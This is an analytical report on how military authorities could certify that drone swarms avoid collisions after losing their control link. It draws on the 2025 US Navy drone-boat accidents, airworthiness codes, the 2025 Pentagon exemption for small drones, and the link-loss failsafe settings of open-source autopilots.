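# Certifying collision avoidance for military swarms that lose their control link

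## How a swarm is controlled and what it loses with the link

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft or boats, that coordinate under one or a few operators. The operators reach the vehicles through a control link, a radio or satellite connection that carries commands out and status reports back. Jamming, distance or an equipment fault can cut the link. A vehicle that has received no valid control message for a set time enters link loss. Its own software must then keep it clear of the rest of the swarm, other traffic and people. Military authorities want evidence that the software can do this before they let a swarm operate. Most of the work on that evidence concerns aircraft, but some of the most instructive accidents have involved boats.

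### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials worked on a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, went over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained video of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) uses the footage to identify the stalled boat as apparently a Corsair, built by Saronic, and the moving one as apparently a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), built by its rival BlackSea Technologies. The GARC seemed to continue on its course after the collision.

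A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a GARC out of a marina at Channel Islands Harbor when the GARC's engine started. The GARC capsized the support boat and threw the boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

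A safety investigation later settled that point. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes how an operator on the dock mistakenly sent the boat a message disabling its safety lock, which was meant to keep it out of autonomous mode during the tow. In autonomous mode the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the towboat. The GARC sped away and swung back and forth across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized. It then turned and drove fast toward the capsized boat. The 80-metre rule should have prevented this, and why it didn't remains unexplained. Another captain put his own boat between them. The episode lasted about three minutes, and the towboat captain had no way to take control of the GARC. The drone boats have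 since gained a physical button that blocks such accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

In Manson's account, the control link carried the wrong message in June, and the software then applied a separation rule that a boat on a tow rope could not satisfy. Nothing in the account suggests that the link failed.

Much less is public about July. Reuters relied on one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause does not establish that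 L3Harris was at fault, and the company said it stood behind its product. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published official finding on the collision.

An authority that had to decide whether such boats may operate together would want answers to at least these questions:

- Was software or a person steering the moving boat at the moment of impact? A GARC allows both.
- Did the two boats exchange positions at all, given that rival companies built them?
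- If they did, and the stalled boat's reports stopped or went out of date, how long did the other boat's software go on trusting the last one?
- At what range could the moving boat's own sensors pick out a low grey hull among waves?
- What did the written requirements say about a member of the group that stops without warning?
- Who could have stopped the moving boat, and how quickly?

### The parts of a swarm

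A swarm's operator mostly sets objectives for the group and leaves the steering to software. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Robert Tollast argues that most of what is now called a swarm is better described as "single operator, multi-platform". He says that groups that react collectively to new situations have not appeared on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

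Besides the control link, a swarm normally has an inter-vehicle link, a separate radio network over which its members exchange positions and plans. This network is often a mesh, in which vehicles relay messages for one another. According to Business Standard, the network in an Indian trial in June 2026 lets every drone continuously share its state, intentions and tasks with all the others.

Each vehicle gets its position from satellite navigation and reports it to its neighbours, so an error in one vehicle's navigation also gives its neighbours the wrong position for that vehicle. Only onboard sensors, such as cameras, radar and laser rangefinders, can detect an object that doesn't report its position.

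The table below shows how each loss affects collision avoidance, assuming that the part stops working completely and the vehicle detects the failure. Spoofing, in which a receiver accepts false signals as real, can be worse than losing the signal because the software keeps using the false data.

| What has failed | What the vehicle still has | Consequence for avoiding collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Neighbours' reports, satellite position, sensors | The software keeps all its inputs. Nobody can order a stop, change the plan or pass on a warning. |
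| Inter-vehicle link | Operator, satellite position, sensors | Neighbours' positions and plans go out of date, unless the operator's station can relay them fast enough. |
| Satellite navigation | Both links, sensors | Each vehicle's estimate of its own position drifts, and so do the reports it sends. Stored boundaries become unreliable. |
| Onboard sensors | Both links, satellite position | Members can still avoid each other. Anything that does not report its position goes unseen. |
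| Both links | Satellite position, sensors | Each vehicle is alone with its stored plan. Spacing depends on that plan and on what the sensors can detect. |
| Both links and satellite navigation | Sensors | As above, but the vehicle also loses track of where it is on the plan. |
| All four | Internal motion sensors only | The vehicle cannot detect anything. It can stop, land or carry on blind. |

Losing only the control link is the mildest case in the table, because the software that keeps the vehicles apart still has all its inputs. In every other row, it loses at least one. An operator adds little to close avoidance even when the link works. A boat at 25 knots covers 80 metres in about six seconds, and two such boats head-on close the same gap in three, which is too fast for someone supervising a few dozen of them. The swarm does lose its supervisor, so nobody can tell it that a rescue helicopter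 is on the way or notice that one member has begun to behave oddly, and that matters more the longer the outage lasts. The vehicles fall back on contingency actions, which are responses programmed in advance, such as holding position or returning.

All this holds only if the vehicles communicate directly with each other. In early experiments at MIT in 2006, which RUSI recounts, a computer on the ground sent the aircraft their data. A swarm built that way loses its coordination when it loses its control link, so the case in the first row of the table becomes the case in the fifth. The same can happen when the two links share a radio band and one jammer blocks both. A report that a swarm "survived link loss" therefore means little unless the reader knows which link failed and whether the other kept working.

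### Three collision hazards

Collisions within the swarm, like the one in July 2025, should be the easiest to prevent, because one force operates both vehicles and can require them to report to each other in a common format.

Other traffic is harder, since a fishing boat or a passing helicopter is not on the inter-vehicle link. The swarm has to detect it, or someone has to keep it away. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel spent the night towing them ashore, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article of November 2025 excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. Four sailors wrote afterwards of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the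 software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said that a software fault had forced the towing of several boats and that testing resumed after a fix, as Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Stopping is the natural response for a boat with no usable instructions, but here, as in July, a stopped boat was the obstacle.

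The remaining hazard is to people and structures below an aircraft or along a shore. They do not manoeuvre out of the way, so their safety depends on where the vehicle is when it fails and what it is carrying. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone boat turned up about three nautical miles inside the Romanian port of Constanta, across from a liquid bulk terminal and a grain terminal, and later blew up. Romanian authorities said jamming at sea had cut its communications, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026). The boat had passed through a gap 60 feet wide to get there, apparently by drifting. Ukraine had warned Romania that it had lost control of the boat, and an evacuation prevented casualties.

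There have been other cases like Constanta. That March, an American-made drone boat with a live warhead washed up on Turkey's Black Sea coast, the fifth out-of-control drone boat found on Turkish shores since September 2025 (Yaylali, 2026, *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey*). The cause of that loss of control is not public, so it may or may not have been a link failure.

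Reducing one of these hazards can increase another. For example, an aircraft that descends as soon as it loses its link gets out of the way of other air traffic but endangers whatever is below it.

### Verification, validation, certification and airworthiness

Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets its written requirements. If boats are required to keep 80 metres from every object, engineers could verify this by sending them toward obstacles a few hundred times and measuring the smallest gap.

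Validation checks whether the requirements suit the work the system will do. The 80-metre rule could pass all of those trials and still be the wrong rule for a boat on a tow rope. The Navy's test team evidently saw the danger, since the plan was to keep autonomy off until the boats were well out to sea. That plan made safety depend on the lock, and a validation exercise with a tired operator on the dock might have shown how easily one message could open it.

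Certification is a formal decision by an authority, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. For example, an aviation authority might review the software analysis and flight records of an eight-aircraft swarm and then approve it to fly over one training range for up to ten minutes without a control link.

Airworthiness is an authority's finding that an aircraft design is safe to fly within stated limits, such as a maximum wind speed or a ban on flight over towns. The finding usually covers a single type of aircraft, so eight airworthy aircraft can still collide with each other. US military rules also exempt small drones, the kind most likely to fly in swarms.

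### The scale of present swarms

The British Army's current test bed has eight aircraft. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reported in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with it and that more trials would follow in 2026 and 2027. A team led by Applied Intuition and another from BlueBear, a Saab company, had supplied competing designs. The development phase ended in April 2026, according to a minister's answer reported by Forces News. In its statement, Dstl gave no separation distances and did not mention a test with the control link cut.

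Other trials this year were similar in size or somewhat larger. In June, Australian, British and American soldiers flew drones over Salisbury Plain that divided a search area among themselves, scanned it and sent back images, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that up to six flew at once. At a US-led exercise in Lithuania, soldiers massed "tens of drones at a time", according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026), though these drones may not have been coordinating with each other.

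Earlier demonstrations exceeded these numbers. Janes (2021) reported a British demonstration in which three operators ran 20 aircraft over two weeks and more than 220 sorties, and RUSI dates a demonstration of 100 small Perdix drones, released from a fighter jet, to late 2016. In Britain, ordinary army operators now fly the eight-aircraft test bed, which makes the question of approval more pressing than it was for a research demonstration.

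Several companies say their swarms already keep working through lost connections, but there is little public detail behind these claims. Tashi Network and DroneVerse, the firms behind the Indian trial, say their drones keep working when some lose connectivity. The only dropout that Business Standard describes in any detail was a drone that returned with a low battery, after which the others divided up its search area. MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) carries Saronic's claim that its boats showed advanced autonomous behaviour "even in comms-disabled environments" during a week at sea with eight Corsairs. The same article reports that operators ashore and on support craft worked continuously throughout. Lockheed Martin says a defensive formation held together at a September exercise while some of its drones were temporarily disconnected.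 Mediafax, which reports the claim, does not specify whether those drones lost contact with the operator, their neighbours or both.

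## Military certification rules and the exemption for small drones

Before accepting a company's claim that its swarm keeps working without a control link, an airworthiness authority needs a list of requirements set in advance and evidence that the swarm meets each one. Authorities have an established process for this for large uncrewed aircraft, which they adapted from the rules for piloted aircraft. The United States has largely dropped this process for the small drones that make up most swarms.

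### From requirements to a flight clearance

The authority and the developer first agree on the certification basis, the set of design requirements the aircraft must meet. Most of these usually come from a published airworthiness code, with additions for the aircraft's role. The US Army, Navy and Air Force share a handbook for this purpose, MIL-HDBK-516C (2014). It lists criteria, their standards and the methods a developer may use to show compliance.

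Engineers then work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed, and grade the result by severity. Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, found this pattern in both the military and the civil standards they reviewed. Suppose a 200-kilogram surveillance drone has a function that keeps it 150 metres from the others in its formation. A failure over an empty range may destroy two aircraft, but over a town, falling wreckage could kill someone, and the engineers would have to grade the failure as catastrophic. Some failures are graded differently because nobody is on board. According to DASA's *Certified Category UAS*, a chapter in the design rules of Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, an engine failure on an uncrewed aircraft may not count as catastrophic.

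The grade determines how much work the software needs. DO-178C, a civil standard published in 2011 that military programmes also use, has five levels, each with a set number of objectives, such as tracing every requirement to a test.

| Level | Worst effect if the software fails | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome on its own |
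| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | No measure of code coverage |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The differences in the last column matter in practice for a swarm. For example, a line of code might turn the drone away if a neighbour is within 150 metres and either the neighbour is closing or its last report is more than a second old. One test with a near, closing neighbour runs the statement, which is enough for level C. Adding a test with a distant neighbour covers both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for level B. Neither test involves an old report, which is what a failing radio network produces. Level A requires at least four tests, including two that differ only in the age of the report. At the lower levels, testers will try the old-report case only if a requirement covers it.

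The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by the severity of a failure and by how much control the software has. Costello and Adams note that the degree of human oversight affects such gradings. An assessment might therefore rate the separation software as less critical because an operator can intervene. That lower rating no longer holds once the control link is lost, because the operator can't intervene without it. An authority clearing a swarm to fly without a link should ask for a grading that assumes no operator can intervene.

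A US military official with the right authority can also accept the remaining risk and let an aircraft fly when its software has not been through all the prescribed work. Civil rules have no such provision, so software that falls short can leave an aircraft without a certificate. A reader of a military approval therefore needs to know whether the evidence was complete or an official accepted the risk of what was missing.

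Certification ends with a clearance that includes operating limits, emergency procedures and warnings. US naval aviation has two main kinds, interim and permanent. An interim flight clearance requires several extra precautions, and naval officials do not intend it for general fleet use. A permanent one requires few such precautions. Costello and Adams point out that two well-known demonstrations of uncrewed aircraft taking on fuel in the air both flew under interim clearances, so their success did not amount to permission for routine use. NASA and the research agency DARPA carried out the first in 2006, and the Navy's X-47B flew the second in 2015.

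### What the codes ask about lost links and collisions

STANAG 4671 is NATO's code for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft above 150 kilograms, and is based on European civil rules for small aeroplanes. A companion code, STANAG 4703, covers lighter aircraft. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) accepts the third edition of STANAG 4671, with a long list of supplements, for its "certified category", which covers aircraft that may fly over towns and in any class of airspace they are equipped for. DASA cautions that, as of about 2021, designers and authorities had not used the code enough to give it a proven safety record.

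STANAG 4671 allows for automated contingency logic when a drone loses its control link. According to DASA, this is because engineers program the behaviour before each mission and everyone can predict the result. A drone that climbs to a set height, flies to a set point and circles there would qualify. STANAG 4671 does not cover what it calls non-deterministic flight, meaning flight not determined in advance or actions that the crew cannot predict.

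That exclusion covers more than machine learning. Eight drones following fixed rules with no randomness might still rearrange themselves after losing the link in a way that depends on gusts, which radio messages arrived and where each drone was. A computer with all those inputs could reproduce the result, but the crew on the ground has none of them, so the flight is unpredictable in the sense relevant to the code.

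STANAG 4671 does not cover collision avoidance with other traffic ("sense and avoid"), cyber security, or the protection of the control link against deliberate interference. An aircraft could therefore satisfy the whole code without anyone having checked how jamming affects it.

DASA leaves the applicant to resolve most of these omissions. A developer whose aircraft will fly non-deterministically, or needs to detect and avoid other aircraft to gain access to airspace, must identify suitable design requirements and propose them for approval. DASA has not yet prescribed requirements for detecting and avoiding traffic. It warns developers not to assume that existing equipment will be suitable, because TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, may rely on manoeuvres that a drone cannot fly. The developer of a swarm would in effect draft its own separation rule and then persuade the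 authority that the rule was good enough. This approach is flexible, but it provides no common standard for judging rival swarms.

Some of the Australian supplements are more specific about a lost link. Developers of armed aircraft should consider whether weapons need to enter a predetermined safe state when the link drops. The flight recorder has to be on the aircraft, because a recorder at the ground station could miss what happened after the link failed. After a collision inside a cut-off swarm, the onboard recorders might be the only evidence of what information each aircraft had.

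The American handbook has general criteria for software, system safety and vehicle control that would apply to a swarm, but Costello and Adams found none written specifically for autonomous systems. DO-178C has no rule on lost links or separation because it addresses whether software meets requirements that others have set. A team could meet every level A requirement in the standard and still produce an unsafe swarm if nobody had specified how old a neighbour's position report may be.

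### The Army's missing criteria for swarms

Rimmer and Helton, engineers in the US Army office that sets airworthiness criteria for the Army's drones, wrote in *Airworthiness Qualification of UAS with Swarming Applications* that for swarming "no standard criteria for airworthiness qualification exists". Their article is undated, but they call their parent command CCDC, an abbreviation the Army used in about 2019 and 2020. The article is good evidence of the position at that time, but the Army may have adopted criteria for swarms since then.

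Despite the lack of criteria, the office had spent the previous year assessing small Group 1 drones, the lightest US military class, in what the article calls representative swarming operations. Several flights succeeded with fewer than 100 aircraft within a range of five kilometres, and adjustable settings in the flight controllers kept them apart. As well as the usual points, the engineers looked at failsafes for loss of command and control, software failsafes and safe separation. The article includes no separation distance and no result from a flight with the control link cut.

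At the time, every Army drone was flying on a release for aircraft that had not met full airworthiness qualification, so swarms were not much of an exception. The Army relied on flight demonstrations, physical inspections and risk assessments instead of the traditional evidence. Rimmer and Helton present this as a way to keep development moving while managing the risk, which seems fair for test flights over a range. However, an Army release of that period gave a commander less assurance than the word "airworthy" suggests.

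### Certifying decisions that pilots now make

An authority that wanted to write certification criteria would first have to deal with everything the present system leaves to the pilot. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, points out that a naval flight clearance covers an aircraft flown by a qualified pilot. Engineers assess the aircraft, and a commanding officer qualifies the pilot, largely on trust in that person's judgement when something goes wrong. If software replaces the pilot, nobody has assessed how well it makes those decisions.

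Costello's dissertation works through one such task, landing a helicopter at an unprepared site. He broke down what a pilot checks into basic requirements and turned them into a specification of when the aircraft may act on its own. He analysed the specification with a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs. Developers can use the resulting protocol, which has eight assessments and 256 possible outcomes, to keep the aircraft inside its cleared limits.

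He also analysed flight tests of an autonomous helicopter landing system. It worked under controlled conditions but failed in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. This is one system and one task, but the result should worry anyone certifying a swarm for link loss, because an outage removes the person who would otherwise deal with the unexpected.

In the last part of the dissertation, Costello simulated 729 combinations of error in a radar and an infrared sensor to find an objective measure of when an aircraft's information about its surroundings is too poor to support a decision. A swarm needs a similar threshold for the reports its aircraft receive from their neighbours, because the reports gradually become outdated and at some age the software has to stop relying on them.

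Costello and Adams developed the idea further after a two-day online meeting in June 2021. Officials from the Navy, Army, Air Force, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration attended, as did manufacturers and academics. The participants agreed on a route to a permanent clearance for one hypothetical case, an uncrewed aircraft that refuels behind a tanker and uses a neural network to find the drogue, the basket at the end of the tanker's hose.

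The scheme does not ask the authority to trust the network. It works like this:

1. Engineers draw a three-dimensional keep-out zone around the tanker, which the receiving aircraft must never enter.
2. Behind the tanker they mark out a "corridor of autonomy", with some room for the drogue to move about. The aircraft may act autonomously only if it will stay inside.
3. Conventional, predictable software brings the aircraft to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue, using satellite navigation relative to the tanker.
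4. The neural network guides the probe over those last few feet. Once the probe is in, the aircraft goes back to satellite navigation.
5. An independent monitor checks positions throughout and overrides any output that would break the limits. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes monitors of this kind.

This approach appeals to authorities because they can examine the boundary and the monitor by familiar methods, including DO-178C, even if they can't predict every output of the network. A working group of the National Airworthiness Council endorsed the results, but they are a consensus about a hypothetical case and are not based on flight tests.

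The scheme would also work less well in a swarm. The corridor is defined relative to a tanker that is not maneuvering to avoid anything and whose position is available to the receiver. An eight-aircraft swarm has 28 pairs to keep apart, and both aircraft in each pair move under their own software. Each would get the other's position over the inter-vehicle link. Such a corridor could survive the loss of the control link, but if the inter-vehicle link also failed, the monitor could not locate the corridor's edges.

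### The exemption of July 2025

The United States has since exempted most small drones from military certification. In the Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (10 July 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the secretaries of the military departments to set airworthiness requirements for uncrewed aircraft, "exempting Group 1 and Group 2 UAS, with few exceptions", which he did not list. Those two groups cover uncrewed aircraft weighing up to 55 pounds.

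The reasoning behind the exemption is that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and that the forces should treat them as cheap consumables. Colonels and Navy captains may now buy, test and train with them. These officers may also test unarmed autonomous drones in controlled environments, in coordination with the installation commander. Hegseth wanted every squad to have expendable drones by the end of 2026.

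He also asked for nightly retraining of models on the day's data and for software updates "within hours", after an automated cybersecurity check and quick authorisation from command. The cybersecurity check should catch tampering, but it doesn't test flight behaviour, so a new version could pass and still turn two drones toward each other. How much retesting an update needs is a separate problem, but the memo sets no minimum for flight safety.

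A less-noticed line in the memo exempts small drones from "STANAG 4856", probably a slip for STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for making control stations and drones of different makes work together. The memo adds that nobody should force small drones to use older military communication formats that raise costs or slow delivery. The department wants full access to the makers' protocols, which would help. But drones of different makes can't use radio to keep apart if they can't read each other's position reports, even if each drone is airworthy.

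### How the Marine Corps applied it, and what changed in 2026

Despite the exemption, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025), a message signed that November to carry out the memo, still requires flight clearances from the Naval Air Systems Command for small drones. Any Marine with the required training may fly a Group 1 drone, but must follow the current interim flight clearance. Group 2 drones need a clearance too, and outside special operations their operators must generally be specialists.

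The message cites an interim clearance for both groups that covers flights ashore and from ships. This appears to be a blanket approval, with one set of conditions for all models instead of a separate case for each. The message does not include the conditions, so it is unclear whether they limit how many drones may fly together or specify what should happen when a link fails. The memo leaves the details to each military department, and Army and Air Force practice may differ.

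Commanders must still report injuries, deaths, property damage and the unintentional loss of a drone through the naval reporting system, even for drones that a unit has built itself. Over time, those reports could show how often small drones collide, if people file them for equipment they regard as expendable.

The weight limit is also open to exceptions. The Marine Corps has a waiver to operate and maintain the TRV-150, a resupply drone in the heavier Group 3, as if it belonged to Group 2. Nothing in the Marine message indicates that the waiver extends to airworthiness, but the lighter rules for Group 2 could encourage requests to classify heavier aircraft that way.

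The Pentagon reorganised its drone programmes in 2026 but does not seem to have reversed the exemption. Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems in the summer, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and were due to discuss those authorities with Congress by the end of 2026. The service secretaries currently decide airworthiness requirements, so the new command might set the rules for small drones itself if it gains similar powers. Owen West, the point of contact for the July 2025 memo, leads the command's planning team.

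By contrast, a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If an AI tool rewrites the code that keeps drones apart, a person now has to approve the change. It is less clear whether retraining a model overnight counts as an AI-generated change, which could matter a good deal for a swarm that learns from each day's flying.

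Elsewhere, there is still pressure to approve equipment quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo of 28 September tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and favours interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk. The memo applies only to equipment for defeating drones.

### Directive 3000.09 and lost communications

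Armed swarms are also subject to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the 2012 edition, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that rule. Its glossary still lists "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure, along with jamming and spoofing. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or obtain further input from an operator. If it can't finish within those limits and its link is down, it must break off.

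Very little of the directive concerns collisions. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against the wrong people or objects. A collision between two drones is not an engagement, even if it happens over friendly troops. The directive does call for system safety work under MIL-STD-882E and for analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and a careful programme would study collisions under both. It exempts unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an unarmed scouting swarm.

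The directive is also hard to apply to weapons that lose their link. It exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, because an operator supervises them. By definition, that operator must be able to stop an attack even when the weapon system fails, and the directive lists lost communications as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon that can be stopped only by radio would not qualify for the exemption. The directive does not make this explicit, and the department may well read it more loosely.

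On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No new edition appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the one to go by.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the order within a week. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American and allied troops if a revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. In the letter, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes at length, he warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary might then have reason to cause an accident deliberately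 by interfering with a hastily fielded system.

### For and against the exemption

The best argument for exempting small drones is that certification takes too long. Under the July 2025 memo, the military would buy drones in small lots that change every few months. A two-year certification would approve a product that its maker had already replaced, and soldiers would go without drones in the meantime. Hegseth wrote that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, and a force that fields them late will also lose people because of the delay.

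Formal certification would also achieve less than it seems to. STANAG 4671 was not meant for aircraft this light, has no rules for avoiding other traffic, and excludes the unpredictable flight that makes a swarm useful. Even before the exemption, the Army had no swarm criteria to apply. Commanders also cannot avoid the problem by keeping an operator in contact with the swarm. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US forces are preparing to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important to them.

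The comparison with munitions is weaker. A shell travels one way, and range staff can work out in advance where it might land and keep people out of that area. A reconnaissance drone loiters and then returns to the troops who launched it. If it loses its link, it could be anywhere its battery and software allow. Munitions also have their own safety reviews, which Hegseth kept for armed drones, giving a weapons board 30 days to respond. An unarmed drone doesn't get that review, and in most cases it doesn't get the aircraft review either.

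Weight is also a poor guide to danger at the upper end of the exemption. Under the U.S. Marine Corps definition, a Group 2 drone can weigh up to 55 pounds and typically flies below 3,500 feet, where helicopters also fly, at less than 250 knots. At its maximum weight and speed, it has about as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car at 60 kilometres per hour. Most small drones are much less dangerous, but the exemption treats them the same way. A 2-kilogram quadcopter at 15 metres per second, for example, has roughly a thousandth of that energy.

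The exemption also doesn't account for how many drones fly together. A swarm of a hundred has 4,950 pairs that could collide. The drones may all be running the same software update from the night before, so a single mistake in it could affect every pair at once.

Wartime urgency doesn't apply to all the flying. Hegseth's memo calls for swarm testing on training ranges and for drones in all major training events by 2027, and much of that will happen in peacetime, near bases and crewed aircraft. Hegseth did ask for "appropriate separation for safety" where units share ranges, and installation commanders still have to work within Federal Aviation Administration rules. But those measures mostly keep other people away from the drones, and they work only while the drones stay in their assigned areas.

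On balance, the exemption makes sense for the airframe but much less sense for the software that keeps the drones in a swarm apart. A drone that costs less than a rifle sight doesn't need a structural analysis, and a squad flying one quadcopter over its own range needs little more than a trained operator. But before thirty drones fly near a helicopter route, someone should at least have switched off their control link in a test and measured how close they came to each other. The memo authorizes a colonel to run that test before the first exercise but doesn't require it.

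## Pre-set responses to link loss and limits on operation

If someone switched off the control link to thirty drones in flight, their next moves would depend mostly on settings chosen before take-off. Each drone has a timer that determines when the link counts as lost, and a stored action to take when that happens. On many small drones, both come from ArduPilot or PX4, two open-source autopilots that hobbyists, companies and some military researchers use. The link-loss logic in these autopilots deals with one aircraft at a time, which causes problems when several aircraft follow it together.

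### From the last message to the contingency action

A ground station shows that it is still there by sending a short "heartbeat" message, typically once a second. For multicopters, which hover on several rotors, ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* sets out this sequence:

1. The last heartbeat arrives. The drone carries on with whatever it was doing.
2. After five seconds without another heartbeat (the default), the software treats the link as lost. At 15 metres per second, the drone has flown 75 metres in that time.
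3. The software checks what the drone is doing. If it has already landed, the motors stop. If it is coming in to land or flying a stored mission, it may continue, provided the owner has chosen that option.
4. Otherwise the drone changes flight mode and begins the stored action, usually a return or a landing. If it has no usable satellite position, it lands instead of returning.

A drone that takes off without ever connecting to a ground station does not carry out any pre-set response to link loss.

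Five seconds is a compromise. With a shorter timer, a brief fade in the signal could send the drone home unnecessarily, while a longer timer lets it fly for longer with nobody in charge. When ArduPilot's developers discussed the five-second trigger, Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, worried that false alarms could lead to unexpected returns and landings. A false alarm is more serious in a swarm, because one drone turning for home may have to cross the paths of seven others that are still on their mission.

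After most kinds of failure, PX4 by default adds a pause in which the drone holds its position for a set number of seconds so that the operator can notice and override the action, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. With the timer at 10 seconds and the pause at 5, a drone would start flying home 15 seconds after the last message. Both sequences confirm the loss of the link only by waiting. Each drone in a swarm could also check whether its neighbours still receive the operator's signal, which would help to tell a broken radio from a jammed area.

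The heartbeat also tests only one direction of the link. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, which covers a stricter set of responses for fixed-wing aircraft, warns that an aircraft may still be receiving heartbeats after the ground station has stopped receiving its reports. The aircraft would then appear lost to the operator, who might clear the landing area for it while it carried on with its mission.

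ArduPilot's two schemes differ in what happens if the link returns during the contingency action. A multicopter continues the action until the operator selects another mode. A fixed-wing aircraft under the stricter scheme normally resumes the part of the mission it was flying when the link failed, although its owner can disable this or limit how many times it happens. Resuming makes sense for a single aircraft, but in a swarm whose links recover at different times, some aircraft would head back out along the routes that others were using to return. The swarm is safer if every aircraft stays in its contingency action until the operator knows which ones are back in contact.

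Jamming can also split a swarm when it affects satellite navigation as well as the control link. If a drone set to return home has lost its satellite position, PX4, like ArduPilot, lands it instead. If a jammer blocks the control link for eight drones and satellite navigation for three of them, five will fly home and three will descend where they are.

### Why an action that is safe for one aircraft can endanger many

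| Contingency action | Hazard from a single aircraft | What a swarm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Nobody can warn it or stop it. | Little, as long as every member continues and the plan kept them apart. |
| Hold position | It uses up its battery, and needs a position fix and enough power to resist the wind. | A drone that stops may be in the path of the one behind. Fixed-wing aircraft have to circle, and their circles can overlap. |
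| Return | It crosses other people's airspace and brings a possibly faulty aircraft back to the launch crew. | All the paths meet at one point, often at one height. |
| Land | It may come down on people, a road or water. | It descends through the heights of the aircraft below. |
| End the flight | It falls out of control. | It falls past the aircraft below, and one shared trigger can bring down the whole swarm. |

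Continuing is often the riskiest choice for a lone aircraft, but in a swarm it is the only action in the table that keeps the aircraft on jointly planned paths.

Drone light shows provide some of the best public evidence on the rest of the table, because they fly hundreds of drones close together and civil investigators publish reports when they go wrong. Most of these drones can't avoid each other. *Security*, a page from the drone-show software maker Skybrush, explains that by default they follow separate stored paths, which designers check for spacing before the flight.

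In July 2023, 427 of the 500 drones in a show at Melbourne's Docklands ended up in the harbour. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the official report by Australia's transport accident investigator (ATSB), describes how the drones met winds of more than twice their limit of 8 metres per second while flying as close as about 1.5 metres apart. The wind pushed them off their paths and they began to collide. The pilot ordered them to hold position, but many could not and sank towards the water at full power, while the pilot's screen still showed most of them as holding. The ground station then lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. By then, some were holding, some were returning and others were landing.

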